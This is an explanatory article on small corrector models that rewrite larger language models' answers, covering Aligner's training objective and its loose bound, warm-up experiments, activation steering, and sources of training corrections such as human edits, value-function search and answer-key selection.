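# Small corrector models that rewrite the outputs of larger language models

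## What a corrector model is

A corrector is a language model, usually a small one, that rewrites the answers of another, usually larger, language model. It reads a question and the larger model's answer, then writes a new version for the user. The larger model does not change. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known corrector, built at Peking University, and includes before-and-after examples.

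In one example, a parent writes that they told their daughter not to watch YouTube and then caught her watching videos on her tablet. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, answers, "You should take away her tablet privileges as a consequence for disobeying you." Aligner rewrites that sentence as a paragraph that acknowledges the parent's anger, recommends an honest conversation about the rules instead of confiscation, and suggests a way for the daughter to earn her privileges back.

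In what follows, the larger model is the upstream model, its first answer is the draft, and the rewritten answer is the correction.

In another printed example, a user asks GPT-4 for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without openly offensive language. GPT-4 suggests a mild remark about the other person's "interesting perspective" and adds a reminder to be respectful. The corrector removes the remark and keeps the reminder. The corrected version is arguably safer but no longer answers the question, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the person judging it cares about.

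### From question to correction

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing one token after another. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights. The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, which is about 7 billion for Alpaca-7B. The vendor of a closed model, such as GPT-4, keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text and get text back through a programming interface (an API).

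The user's question goes to the upstream model, which writes a draft. A few lines of ordinary software then insert the question and the draft into a fixed template and send the result to the corrector. Aligner's template opens with the instruction "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless", followed by the question and the draft. The corrector's output goes to the user.

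Call the question $x$, the draft $y_o$ and the correction $y_c$, and write $\pi$ for the upstream model and $\mu$ for the corrector. The two together behave like a single new model:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y_o} \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The chance that a user receives a particular correction is the chance of a draft multiplied by the chance that the corrector turns that draft into this correction, summed over every draft the upstream model might write. Nobody can compute that sum because there are far too many possible drafts. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, had written down the same decomposition two years earlier. They approximate the sum by generating one draft and then one correction of it. They can also feed the correction back in to be corrected again.

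The corrector has access to the upstream model's knowledge only through the draft. If GPT-4 could have answered a question well but wrote a one-line refusal, the corrector receives only the question and the refusal, and must supply the rest from its own much smaller store of knowledge.

Designers also have to decide what the corrector should do when the draft is already fine. Aligner has no special handling for this case, so it has to reproduce the good draft token by token. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) instead prompts the corrector with a definition of a safety risk and instructions to return a harmless version of the message, or an empty string if it finds no harm. The prompt also includes an instruction to put the correction inside a marker, because the model sometimes added explanations in formats that software could not easily strip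 out.

### Why not train the large model instead?

The usual ways of improving a language model's answers all change its weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions with good answers, to make those answers more probable. Other methods use preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same question with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these pairs to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

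A corrector also goes through supervised fine-tuning, with the question and the draft as input and the correction as the target. This training updates the corrector's weights and leaves the larger model's weights unchanged.

People who rent a closed model can't adjust its weights, which is reason enough to use a corrector. For people who do have the weights, the argument for a corrector is that it takes fewer resources to train. Ji and colleagues estimate that RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.25 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector, and DPO 1.125 times. For a 70-billion-parameter model the ratios rise to 22.5 and 11.25, because the corrector stays the same size while the model being trained is ten times larger. These estimates are based on parameter counts and assume that all four models RLHF keeps in memory are the same size. The 70-billion-parameter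 comparison also assumes that a 7-billion-parameter corrector is good enough for a model that large, which has to be tested.

Some forms of fine-tuning use fewer resources by training only a small set of added parameters. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) point out that these methods still require loading the whole model and computing gradients through it. They also note that fine-tuning a large model for one task can make it worse at others. A corrector doesn't affect performance on other tasks, provided that the operator uses it only for the tasks it was trained on.

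Requirements can also change after a model is released. A new kind of harmful request may appear, or a customer may want a different tone. Retraining a small corrector is faster than another round of RLHF, and a corrector that takes the definition of harm as part of its prompt might need only a new definition. Translation agencies faced this problem earlier. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) lists reasons for correcting a translation system from outside, including that agencies often use third-party engines they cannot adapt, and that a general-purpose engine may not use the vocabulary or style a job requires.

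A corrector does, however, add to the cost of running the system. Every question requires two models, and the corrector cannot start until the draft is complete. Ji and colleagues list the extra inference cost as a limitation and suggest correctors of half a billion parameters as one remedy. Because the corrector adds this cost to every request, at high enough volume it could cost more than the one-time expense of training the large model.

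### Four methods that look similar

Several other techniques also leave the upstream model's weights unchanged or nearly unchanged and are easy to confuse with correction. They differ in when they act and how much access to that model they need.

| Method | When it acts | What it produces | Access to the upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | After the draft | A new answer | Text of the draft |
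| Reranker | After several drafts | One of those drafts, unchanged | Text of several drafts |
| Critic | After the draft | A score or comment | Text of the draft, plus a model that can act on the comment |
| Prompt rewriter | Before the draft | A reworded question | Permission to send text |
| Next-token methods | While the model writes | Altered token probabilities | Probabilities at every step, often the weights too |

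A reranker can never do better than the best draft in its pool. To measure how much this matters, Vernikos and colleagues tested a reranker that picked the draft closest to the reference answer, which a reranker wouldn't normally have. The task was to describe a restaurant from a list of facts, and the score was ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference. PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google model, scored 35.1 by itself. The reranker raised that to 37.1, while a corrector without access to the reference reached 45.6. On correcting grammar, though, the same kind of reranker scored slightly higher than the corrector (63.9 against 62.5 on that task's own measure). The limit matters most when all the drafts are poor. The distinction between rerankers and correctors is also less clear than the table suggests, since this corrector reads five drafts at once and can take a phrase from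 each.

A critic produces feedback that another model uses to rewrite the answer. *FactCorrector* (2026) formally defines a critic as a mapping from a question and an answer to feedback, which may be a number or a sentence. A separate "refine model" then maps the question, answer and feedback to a new answer. A basic corrector maps the question and draft directly to the new answer. The two are easy to combine, and Welleck and colleagues define their corrector with feedback as an optional input. But if the upstream model has to do the rewriting, every revision requires another pass through that larger model.

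A prompt rewriter rewords the user's question to help the upstream model interpret it correctly. Like a corrector, it reads and writes only text, so it works with closed models. But it runs before the upstream model produces a draft, so it can't correct mistakes in the draft.

The remaining group of methods acts while the upstream model is generating text. Ji and colleagues give the example of inference-time policy adapters, in which a lightweight model multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by its own. Newer methods work on logits, the raw scores from which a model computes those probabilities. To imitate an individual author's style without fine-tuning and storing a model for each author, *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fine-tuning would have shifted the logits and applies that shift directly. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*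 (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inserts an extra layer near the model's input and blends the resulting logits with the original ones, so that a user can set the strength of the change. These methods give finer control than editing finished text, but a customer who receives only text can't use them.

Altering a model's word probabilities mid-sentence can also make the text less fluent. Welleck and colleagues compared their corrector with three methods that do this, using each to make GPT-2, a small older model, less toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, where lower means more natural text. GPT-2 alone scored 11.3, the corrector 11.8, and the three other methods between 25 and 43.

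### Thirty years of post-editing

Correctors began in machine translation, where fixing a machine's output by hand is called "post-editing". In *Automated Postediting of Documents* (1994), Knight and Chander proposed automating part of that work with modules that would be separate from any particular translation system and work with all of them. Their example program inserted articles into English text that lacked them, a constant problem in translations from Japanese, which has no articles. For instance, "Company said fastener business" becomes "The company said the fastener business". The program chose between "the" and "a" or "an" with 78% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing "the". They also sketched a more ambitious module that would learn from pairs of raw and corrected translations.

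Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007), in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, built a system close to that sketch. Canada's national job site ran its advertisements through a commercial translation program and paid people to fix the results, which produced a large collection of drafts matched with human corrections. They trained a statistical translation system to "translate" the drafts into the corrections, and its output was markedly better than the drafts. The field later moved to neural networks but kept the same arrangement. *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (2020) describes the standard setting as a black box, in which the post-editor reads the source text and the translation but has no access to the system that produced the translation.

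Welleck and colleagues applied the idea to general language models in 2022. Their corrector for arithmetic word problems had 1.3 billion parameters and improved the output of GPT-3, which has perhaps 175 billion, although in that test it revised only drafts already known to be wrong. They call the pair of models a "self-corrector", but that term now usually refers to a single model that revises its own answer. LMCor, the corrector that Vernikos and colleagues used for the restaurant descriptions, followed a year later and had 250 million parameters. Each version learned one well-defined task from a dataset of reference answers.

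Aligner extended correctors beyond a single task. Ji and colleagues trained correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on general questions, with drafts from open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. They then used the same correctors to rewrite drafts from eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose drafts were not used in training.

In the earlier systems, the corrector was often smaller than the upstream model but no weaker at the task. LMCor's underlying network, trained on the restaurant task and working alone, scores 45.3 to PaLM's 35.1, because it has learned from 35,000 examples and PaLM has seen only five. Simard and colleagues found that post-editing gained almost nothing when the translator and the post-editor had learned from the same data. These results suggest that a corrector helps when it has something the upstream model lacks.

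It is much less clear how a 2-billion-parameter model could improve GPT-4's answers to open-ended questions. Knight and Chander hoped that turning bad English into good English would be easier to learn than translating Japanese. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that Aligner can focus on what an answer should be like, because the upstream model does the answering. But GPT-4 itself wrote a large share of Aligner's training corrections, so some of Aligner's skill may come from GPT-4.

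## How a corrector learns to copy or change a draft

Aligner starts out as an ordinary pretrained language model: Google's Gemma for the 2-billion-parameter version and Meta's Llama 2 for the two larger ones. Ji and colleagues then fine-tune it on about 50,000 triples of a question, a draft and a correction. Human annotators, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote the corrections. The training objective is

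$$\min_{\phi}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_o,\,y_c)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

As before, $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the draft, $y_c$ the correction and $\mu$ the corrector. The new symbols are $\phi$ for the corrector's weights, $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of triples and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over that set. The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability that the corrector, with its current weights, gives to the whole correction. This logarithm is never above zero, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one.

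The corrector writes one token at a time, so the penalty for a correction is a sum of penalties for its tokens:

$$-\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) = -\sum_t \log \mu_\phi(y_{c,t} \mid y_{c,<t},\, y_o,\, x)$$

At position $t$, the corrector's input is the question, the draft and the correction's tokens before $t$. Training adjusts the weights to make the correction's next token more probable. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the corrector gives it, measured in nats. A probability of 0.37 gives a loss of about 1 nat, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01.

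Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the objective $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, where $\theta$ is the weights of the model being trained. Aligner's objective differs only in adding the draft to the input, which changes a single call in the training code that Ji and colleagues print. Because the draft is only an input, training can use stored drafts without running the upstream model. Unlike DPO on the same pair, the objective does not push the draft's probability down relative to the correction's.

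### The bound on the composed system

Ji and colleagues justify this objective with an argument about the upstream model and the corrector together. It starts from the formula in the previous section, in which the composed system's probability of a correction, $\pi'(y_c \mid x)$, is a sum with one term for each draft that the upstream model $\pi$ might write. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. Keep only the term for the draft in the training set:

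$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking logarithms preserves the inequality and turns the product into a sum. Multiplying by −1 reverses it, and averaging over the data gives

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi'(y_c \mid x)] \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y_o \mid x)]$$

The left side is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the composed system, treated as one model that should answer $x$ with $y_c$. The first term on the right is Aligner's objective. The second doesn't depend on the corrector's weights, so it doesn't affect training. Lowering the objective therefore lowers an upper bound on the fine-tuning loss, and Ji and colleagues conclude that this "ensures that $y_c$ is effectively learned".

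In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues mistakenly wrote an equals sign in place of the inequality and left out the sum over drafts. The product $\mu\pi$ is the probability of getting this particular draft and then this correction, so it leaves out every other draft that could have led to the same correction.

The repaired inequality is true but guarantees very little, because the leftover term measures how improbable a whole draft is. If the upstream model's loss averages 1 nat per token on a 100-token draft, the leftover term is 100 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Even if training reduces the corrector's own penalty to zero, the inequality guarantees only that the composed system's loss is at most 100 nats. An ordinary fine-tuned model that has never read a draft has the same loss if it averages 1 nat per token on a 100-token correction,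 so the bound doesn't show that a perfect corrector is better than that model.

How far the true loss lies below the ceiling depends on how the corrector behaves. For a single triple, the gap is exactly

$$-\log P(y_o \mid y_c, x)$$

The gap measures how improbable the draft remains once the question and the correction are known. It is zero if the corrector copies word for word, because the correction then identifies the draft. It is the full 100 nats if the corrector turns every draft into the same refusal, because the correction then gives no information about the draft. The bound is therefore loose when many different drafts lead to the same correction, which is common when a corrector replaces harmful answers.

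The drafts in the training set came from eight open models, so for a system built on a closed model such as GPT-4, $\pi(y_o \mid x)$ would be GPT-4's probability of writing an answer that Alpaca or Vicuna wrote, which is probably even smaller.

None of this counts against the objective, which has a simpler justification. The corrector is trained on the same task it performs in use, which is to write an answer given a question and a draft. The average penalty is lowest when the corrector gives each possible correction the same probability that the teacher (the person or model who wrote the corrections) would give it for that question and draft. Minimising the penalty therefore trains the corrector to imitate the teacher's editing. Whether that produces good answers depends on two things the bound doesn't address: how good the teacher's corrections were and how closely the drafts in use resemble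 those in training.

The composed system's fine-tuning loss may not be the right target. The teacher wrote each correction for one draft. Given a different draft, a different correction may be just as good, but a system that produces it would still have a higher loss.

### What "residual" means here

Ji and colleagues describe Aligner as learning the "correctional residuals" between better and worse answers. In statistics, a residual is the difference between an observed value and a predicted one. Aligner's use of the word comes from residual networks, or ResNets, a design for deep image-recognition networks in which each block computes an adjustment and adds it to its own input:

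$$\text{output} = z + F(z)$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers and $F$ is the part of the block that training can change. If $F$ produces only zeros, $z$ passes through unchanged. The block has to learn only what to alter, because the addition preserves the rest. The addition also gives the training signal a direct route back through many layers, where it would otherwise tend to fade.

Aligner's software joins the question and the draft into one long input, and the corrector then writes the whole answer from the first token. It doesn't add its output to the draft, as a ResNet block adds its output to its input. The diagram in which Ji and colleagues compare the two designs has a plus sign in the ResNet block and the word "concat" in Aligner. Their objective uses only the probability of the complete correction $y_c$, not a difference between $y_c$ and the draft $y_o$. A corrector could ignore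 the draft and answer the question by itself, in which case the training would amount to ordinary fine-tuning.

A corrector has to learn to copy, and it can make a mistake at any token. If it copies each token of a 200-token draft correctly with a probability of 99.9%, it copies the whole draft without errors about 82% of the time. At 99% per token, that falls to about 13%.

The corrector learns to copy because the corrections in its training data overlap with the drafts. The more of a draft the teacher keeps, the more the corrector can lower its loss by using the draft. Suppose a 100-token correction keeps 80 tokens of its draft. A corrector that ignores the draft might have a loss of 1 nat per token, or 100 nats in total. A corrector that has learned to copy might have a loss of 0.01 nats on each of the 80 kept tokens and 1 nat on each of the other 20, or about 21 nats in total.

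The instructions to the teacher therefore matter a great deal. Ji and colleagues prompt GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat to make "as few modifications as possible" and to change nothing if the answer is already harmless. But in the only worked example in those prompts, about a user who wants to embarrass someone in return for being embarrassed, the edited answer shares hardly a phrase with the original. A corrector trained on targets like that one will learn to rewrite bad drafts wholesale.

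Aligner both copies and changes drafts in its published outputs. In one example, a user demands a social security number to steal an identity, and Llama2-70B-Chat refuses. Aligner copies the first few sentences of the refusal exactly, drops a remark about offensive language and adds advice on protecting personal information. In the YouTube example from the previous section, Aligner keeps little of Alpaca's one-sentence answer except the phrase about the daughter's tablet privileges.

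Average lengths give a rough idea of how much text the corrector must be changing. Aligner increases the average length of Claude 2's answers from 26 to 90, so about 70% of the resulting text would be new even if the corrector kept every word of every draft. "Copy and correct" is therefore a poor description of what Aligner does to Claude 2's answers. It shortens Llama2-7B-Chat's answers from an average of 269 to 202, so it removes at least a quarter of the draft text.

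*Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. Its corrector copies a sentence if it is right and rewrites it if it is wrong or unsatisfactory. Its designers also call what the corrector learns a residual, but it too produces text instead of adding an adjustment to its input.

### Warm-up on copied answers

The architecture doesn't make the corrector copy a draft by default, so Ji and colleagues propose teaching it to copy first. In a warm-up stage, the corrector trains on triples in which the target is the draft itself, which produces what they call an "identity Aligner". Training then continues on the real corrections. They call the two stages together Residual Correction.

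A warm-up on copies could plausibly help because of how the penalty works. When the corrector gives probability $p$ to the right token, the slope of the penalty with respect to that token's raw score is $p - 1$. The size of the slope is only 0.01 for a kept token at $p = 0.99$, but 0.9 for a changed token at $p = 0.1$. After the warm-up, most of the training signal therefore comes from the places where the teacher changed something, which is the closest the method comes to learning a difference. But a corrector might learn to copy so quickly that it hardly needs a separate stage. Ji and colleagues scored Aligner-7B at several points during training and found that it had learned the correction pattern relatively quickly.

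The warm-up experiment compared correctors whose copying stage used 2, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of a 50,000-example training set with a corrector that had no warm-up. The correctors rewrote drafts from GPT-4, Alpaca-7B and two Llama 2 chat models. The drafts answered questions from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two collections meant to draw out harmful answers.

In the final version, Ji and colleagues plot the results as Elo scores, which are ratings computed from wins and losses, as in chess. They conclude that warm-up improves the finished corrector and works best in the range "10k to 50k", although the largest warm-up they list is 25,000 examples. Only the first version gives the results as numbers, and in those a warm-up of 10,000 examples did best. The table below gives three of its sixteen rows. Each figure is a net win rate, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including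 draws. A negative figure means the larger warm-up won. The last column comes from a different experiment in the same version and shows how often Aligner-7B's corrections beat the uncorrected drafts.

| Drafts and measure | None vs 1,000 | 1,000 vs 5,000 | 5,000 vs 10,000 | None vs 10,000 | 10,000 vs 25,000 | Correction vs draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, harmlessness, HarmfulQA | −72.1% | −70.1% | −67.6% | −67.3% | +68.1% | +70.7% |
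| GPT-4, harmlessness, BeaverTails | −26.6% | −26.7% | −26.9% | −27.0% | +27.4% | +25.8% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, helpfulness, HarmfulQA | +8.0% | +6.1% | +6.9% | +5.7% | −6.1% | −5.7% |

These numbers are hard to believe as comparisons between warm-up sizes. In the Alpaca row, a corrector warmed up on 1,000 copied examples is much safer than one with no warm-up. Increasing the warm-up to 5,000 examples and then to 10,000 adds a gain of almost the same size each time, yet the total gain from none to 10,000 is no larger than any single step. Increasing it to 25,000 then reverses the gain. Within each row, the figures have nearly the same magnitude, which is also close to the margin of corrections over drafts. There is no reason why the effect of warm-up should match the effect of having a corrector at all. Perhaps some of the comparisons were against uncorrected drafts, but that is a guess.

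Even if the numbers were sound, the design couldn't separate the effect of the warm-up from the effect of longer training, because a corrector with a 10,000-example warm-up gets those examples on top of the full set of corrections. A fairer control would train on corrections for the same number of extra steps.

Warm-up may not matter much in practice. In the first version of their paper, Ji and colleagues say they commonly "bypass the warm-up step" and train directly on the corrections. The final version drops this remark and says that finding the right share of warm-up is difficult and takes more training resources.

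### A direction that sets the amount of change

Ji and colleagues also looked inside a trained Aligner-7B to see what determines whether it copies or changes a draft. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction in activations is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers can sometimes find a direction that corresponds to a recognisable behaviour, then strengthen or weaken that behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction as the model generates text.

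To find a direction for correction, Ji and colleagues first had the corrector rewrite a set of drafts. They then ran it on the same questions and drafts twice, once with the opening of the draft as the output so far, as if the corrector were copying, and once with the opening of its own rewrite. (The labels in their printed formulas appear to be swapped, with the draft's opening in the "correction" set and the rewrite's in the "copy" set.) They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to extract a single vector $V_c$.

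Then they let the corrector write new answers while adding $\alpha V_c$ to its activations, with $\alpha$ as an adjustable strength. They measured the amount of change as

$$D = \frac{L(y_o, y_c)}{|y_o|}$$

where $L$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the correction, and $|y_o|$ is the draft's length in tokens. An exact copy scores 0.

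As $\alpha$ increased from −1 to 0.5, the average of $D$ rose roughly in a straight line, with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. At the low end the corrector copied drafts directly, and at the high end it changed them much more than usual. Each plotted point is an average over many drafts, so $\alpha$ may predict the change to a single draft less well.

This is decent evidence that the corrector has an internal quantity that controls how much it rewrites, and that this quantity varies by degrees instead of switching between two modes. It is less clear that the quantity is correction as such, because some of what $V_c$ controls may be length. $D$ can exceed 1 only when the correction is longer than the draft, since substituting every token is enough to turn a draft into any other text of the same length. The plot's scale runs up to 4, a score that requires a correction at least four times as long as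 its draft.

Ji and colleagues have weaker evidence for which layers determine how much the corrector changes a draft. They took two question-and-draft pairs and measured how strongly each layer's activations pointed along $V_c$ during the first 20 tokens of output. One pair showed strong correction activity and the other a tendency to copy, and the two differed mostly in the early layers. They infer that the early layers set the degree of correction according to the draft's quality, and that the middle and late layers carry it out. But two examples can differ in topic, length and tone as well as in quality. A better test would use the same draft with and without a single planted error. Another useful test would add $V_c$ in the early layers alone, then in the late layers alone, and compare the effects.

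The experiment also doesn't show whether the changes are right. Levenshtein distance counts edits regardless of their effect. Deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" makes the advice dangerous but counts as one edit, while replacing a stiff greeting with a warm one might take twenty. The steering results include only edit distances, not scores for helpfulness or harmlessness at different values of $\alpha$.

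The amount of text a corrector copies is a poor measure of the quality of its answer, as one of Aligner's printed examples shows. A user is proud of having built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat replies with congratulations and an offer of help. Aligner-13B copies the first three sentences of that reply exactly, but then makes the answer worse by adding new material that ends in a rambling sentence of more than 60 words about "lending an ear (or two)" to people who don't know how to achieve what they want.

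An operator who could set $\alpha$ could control how cautious the corrector is. Lowering $\alpha$ should reduce the break rate, the share of right drafts that the corrector makes wrong, but it would also leave more wrong drafts unchanged.

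## Where the training corrections come from

A corrector learns to imitate the corrections in its training data, so their source limits what it can learn. Developers can ask people or a stronger model to edit drafts. They can also generate many answers and score them to find the better ones. If a question has a known answer, they can select reasoning that reaches it.

An example from Welleck and colleagues helps to compare these approaches. The task is to calculate how many hours of television Ralph watches in a week if he watches four hours a day from Monday to Friday and six hours a day at the weekend. The draft is a short program that computes 4 × 7 + 6 × 7 and prints 70. The correct calculation is 4 × 5 + 6 × 2, which gives 32.

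### Edits by people and stronger models

For Aligner, Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 distinct questions from sources including the Stanford Alpaca instruction set, conversations shared on ShareGPT, and the HH-RLHF preference dataset. Open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters drafted answers. Filtering left 57,000 question-draft pairs, about two per question, and the 50,000 triples came from these.

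In Ji and colleagues' training data, GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The remaining 23% have no stated source. The researchers kept drafts that already met their principles, which may account for some of that 23%.

The human annotators worked in two stages. They first read the draft and wrote a harmless answer to the question. They then used the question, the draft and the harmless answer to write the final correction, aiming for helpfulness. A bare refusal could pass the first stage but would need more work in the second.

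GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had narrower instructions. Besides the rule about leaving harmless answers alone, their prompts included instructions to remove harmful content and add no outside information, but none to fix factual mistakes. If GPT-4 followed these instructions on Ralph's problem, it would return the program unchanged, because a wrong total is harmless. The resulting triple would train the corrector to copy the mistake. A human annotator who noticed the mistake might fix it in the helpfulness stage.

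The quality of the corrections also matters. When Ji and colleagues scored their data, Llama2-70B-Chat's uncorrected drafts were safer on average than the training corrections. On BeaverTails, Aligner-7B's net win rate for harmlessness was only 2.4% when correcting that model's drafts, compared with 47.0% when correcting Alpaca-7B's. This is consistent with a corrector being unable to get much safer than the corrections it was trained on, although very safe drafts also leave little room for improvement.

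Developers can avoid paying for edits by using existing preference data, with the rejected answer as the draft and the preferred answer as the correction. Ji and colleagues trained correctors on three such datasets and used them to rewrite Alpaca-7B's answers. Judges compared the rewrites with answers from versions of Alpaca-7B fine-tuned by RLHF or DPO, and the rewrites won all twelve comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, with net win rates from 3.4% to 33.3%. So a corrector can learn from pairs in which neither answer is an edit of the other, though such pairs probably share less text than a draft and its edit would, and so probably teach the corrector to copy less.

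### Who is the real supervisor?

Ji and colleagues connect Aligner to "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and may outperform it. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Aligner-7B seems to be an encouraging example because, although it is far weaker than GPT-4, its corrections beat GPT-4's drafts by an average net win rate of 17.5% on helpfulness and 26.9% on harmlessness.

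Aligner learned what to change from GPT-4 and human annotators. During data collection, GPT-4 might remove a dangerous suggestion from an Alpaca draft. After training on thousands of such edits, Aligner makes a similar edit to a draft by GPT-4. In that case, Aligner is correcting GPT-4 using what it learned partly from GPT-4 itself.

This can still be useful, because GPT-4 had a finished draft and an instruction to look for harm when it wrote the corrections, whereas a user gives it only a question. It may be easier to find a fault in a text than to avoid the fault while writing. The human corrections may also contain judgements that GPT-4 would not have made.

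I don't think this makes Aligner good evidence that a weak model can supervise a strong one by itself.

It is better evidence that a small model can learn the editing habits of stronger supervisors and apply them with little compute. One way to distinguish the two would be to train a corrector only on the human corrections, about 13,500 triples if the 27% applies to the finished dataset, and test whether it still improves GPT-4's answers. Even then, the corrector would still be learning from supervisors, in this case the human annotators.

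### Searching for better answers with a score

Welleck and colleagues' method, self-corrective learning, doesn't need anyone to write corrections. It needs a value function, which is a program that gives any answer a number. For arithmetic, the value is 1 if the answer is a program that runs and prints the right result, and 0 otherwise. Training then goes as follows:

1. The upstream model writes several answers to each training question, and these go into a pool.
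2. The value function scores every answer.
3. The software pairs each answer with every higher-scoring answer to the same question. The worse one serves as the draft and the better one as the correction.
4. The corrector trains on a sample of these pairs, with the same kind of loss as Aligner.
5. The corrector rewrites answers from the pool, the new answers get scores and join the pool, and the process returns to step 3.

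The sampling in step 4 favours corrections that improve the score a lot and stay close to the draft. For a draft $y$, the probability of choosing the correction $y'$ is

$$P(y' \mid y) = \frac{\exp\big(a\,[v(y') - v(y)] + b\,s(y, y')\big)}{Z(y)}$$

Here $v$ is the value function, $s$ measures how similar the two answers are, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each one counts. Dividing by $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities for each draft add up to one.

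Suppose the pool for Ralph's problem contains the program that prints 70 and two programs that print 32. One of these two differs from the draft only in two numbers, and the other has a different structure. Both have a value of 1, so only their similarity to the draft affects how often training picks each one. If their similarities are 0.9 and 0.3 and $b$ is 5, training picks the closer program about 20 times as often. The corrector is therefore trained mostly to change the two 7s and keep the rest, as Welleck and colleagues' trained corrector did with this problem.

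In the main arithmetic experiments, the upstream model and the corrector were both versions of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of problems solved. The last two columns can be calculated from the others because the two ways of using the corrector differ only in what happens to correct drafts.

| Problems | Drafts alone | Every draft corrected | Only wrong drafts corrected | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
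|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% |

On GSM8K, the corrector made about a third of the correct drafts wrong. The overall score still rose because so few drafts were correct. The pairing rule may explain some of these errors. A correct program already has the highest possible value, so it never serves as a draft in training, and the corrector is given no examples of leaving a correct draft unchanged.

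Welleck and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using the four arithmetic datasets and correcting only wrong drafts. Choosing pairs at random instead of by the formula lowered the score only from 78.2% to 77.3%. Dropping the requirement that the correction score higher than the draft lowered it to 62.4%. Leaving out step 5 lowered it to 73.5%, and lowered the GSM8K score from 24.0% to 17.6%. GPT-Neo rarely solves GSM8K problems, so the pool probably contains few correct programs until the corrector starts adding its own.

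The method also works with scores that allow partial credit. In one task, a model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. The corrector raised the share of required words included from 91.4% to 94.6%. A decoding method called NeuroLogic, which enforces the required words as the model writes, reached 97.7% but took two and a half times as long per sentence.

For toxicity, the score came from Perspective API, a service that rates how offensive a text is. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and the corrector reduced the chance that at least one was toxic from 52% to 2.6%. The best reinforcement learning method in the comparison reduced it to 3.5%. Perspective API also scored the final test, so the corrector was tested on the same measure used to train it.

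A toxicity score can miss a change in meaning, as one printed example shows. The prompt begins a sentence about what a speaker named Waters called the Trump administration, and GPT-2 continues it with insults in quotation marks. The corrector replaces them with a remark that the administration's support for a trade agreement was "a total non-event". The new sentence is more polite, but it attributes different words to Waters. The value function measured only toxicity, so nothing in training discouraged this.

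For code, a test suite can provide the score, and some repair models learn from it by reinforcement learning.

### Selecting reasoning by its final answer

Many question sets have an answer key but no worked solutions. Welleck and colleagues used these keys to score programs, and other methods use them to select reasoning written in ordinary language.

Kim, Kim and Yang (2024) do this in *Learning to Correct for QA Reasoning with Black-box LLMs*, which introduces a corrector called CoBB. They collect right and wrong reasoning from the closed model they want to correct. Any wrong attempt at a question can be paired with any right one, which gives far more pairs than they need, so they use a genetic algorithm to look for a small subset that is statistically similar to the whole collection. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The corrector then learns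 to make the right reasoning more probable and the wrong reasoning less probable. For Ralph's problem, it would train on a contrast between an explanation that ends in 70 and one that ends in 32, which Aligner's training doesn't include.

In *DICE* (2025), the small model writes its own training corrections. The large model first answers each training question. The small model reads that answer, writes its own reasoning and gives a final answer, with two worked examples to guide it. Only reasoning that leads to the right answer goes into the training set. After two rounds, the small model had produced usable reasoning for over 90% of the training questions. Some of that success may come from copying the large model's answer when it was already right.

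In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues give models of up to 13 billion parameters correct solutions to help them criticise their own wrong answers, then build training data from these critiques. This needs little help from a stronger model.

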